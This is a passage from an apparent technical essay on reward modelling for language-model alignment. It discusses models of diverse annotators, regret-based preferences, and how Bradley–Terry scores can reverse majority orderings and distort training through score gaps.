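**Models of diverse annotators.** Other methods keep scores but allow them to vary between people. MaxMin-RLHF estimates rewards for different groups and trains the language model to serve the worst-off group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits several reward functions to make the share that favours an answer match the share of annotators who favour it. Both methods can represent a cycle in the pooled choices, but they assume that each group or reward function has a complete and transitive ordering.

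*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead gives each answer a mean score and a spread. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the answer with the higher mean wins more than half the time, whatever the spreads. Such a model therefore cannot produce a cycle of majorities, though it can violate the restriction on odds.

**Regret-based models.** W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that when people compare two clips of behaviour, such as a robot crossing a room, they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. The usual model assumes that they prefer the clip with more total reward.

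Suppose one clip shows a robot that starts in a bad position and gets a reward of −2, the best it could have done, and a second shows a robot that gets 1 when it could have got 5. The usual model predicts that annotators will prefer the second clip, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the first. The regret model assumes that annotators can tell what the best behaviour would have been. It changes the assumed planner but still gives each clip a single number, so it doesn't test transitivity.

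### Is a correct order enough?

One defense of Bradley–Terry reward models is that they only need to rank better answers above worse ones. Developers sometimes use them this way, generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In that case, errors in the predicted odds do no harm if the order is right.

Leaderboards give this defence some support. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the Arena scores for related models, no model moved by more than three places. In *Whose Gold?*, two groups of annotators disagreed substantially about individual items, yet produced identical rankings of six models. But the same amount of disagreement would have had a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models. A leaderboard also averages thousands of votes on each model, whereas a reward model has to rank answers that nobody has judged.

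Fitting the wrong formula can change the order of the answers even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three answers 100 times. They choose a over b 55 times, a over c 55 times, and b over c 95 times. The majority order is therefore a, b, c. But when every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by total wins, so b comes first with 140 wins and a comes second with 110.

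Strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition, rules out this reversal because it requires a to beat c at least as often as b does, which is 95 times. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in the choices of every language model it tested. That result does not measure how often human annotators violate the condition.

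Reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between scores. With a penalty of strength β = 1, two answers that were equally likely at first end up with probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent if their scores differ by 1, and 80 and 20 per cent if they differ by 1.37.

The gaps between scores also matter for risk, because training maximises the average score. Suppose a bad answer scores 0, a mediocre one 2 and a great one 3. A language model that gives great answers 90 per cent of the time and bad ones otherwise averages 2.7, so training favours it over one that is always mediocre. If the mediocre answer scored 2.8, the order of the three answers would be the same, but training would favour the model that is always mediocre. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* suggests asking people directly to choose between such distributions of answers, and reports no known experiment in training language models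 that does so.

When majorities form a cycle, the reward model has no correct order to learn. Whether a chatbot gives response a, b or c, two thirds of annotators would have preferred one of the other two.
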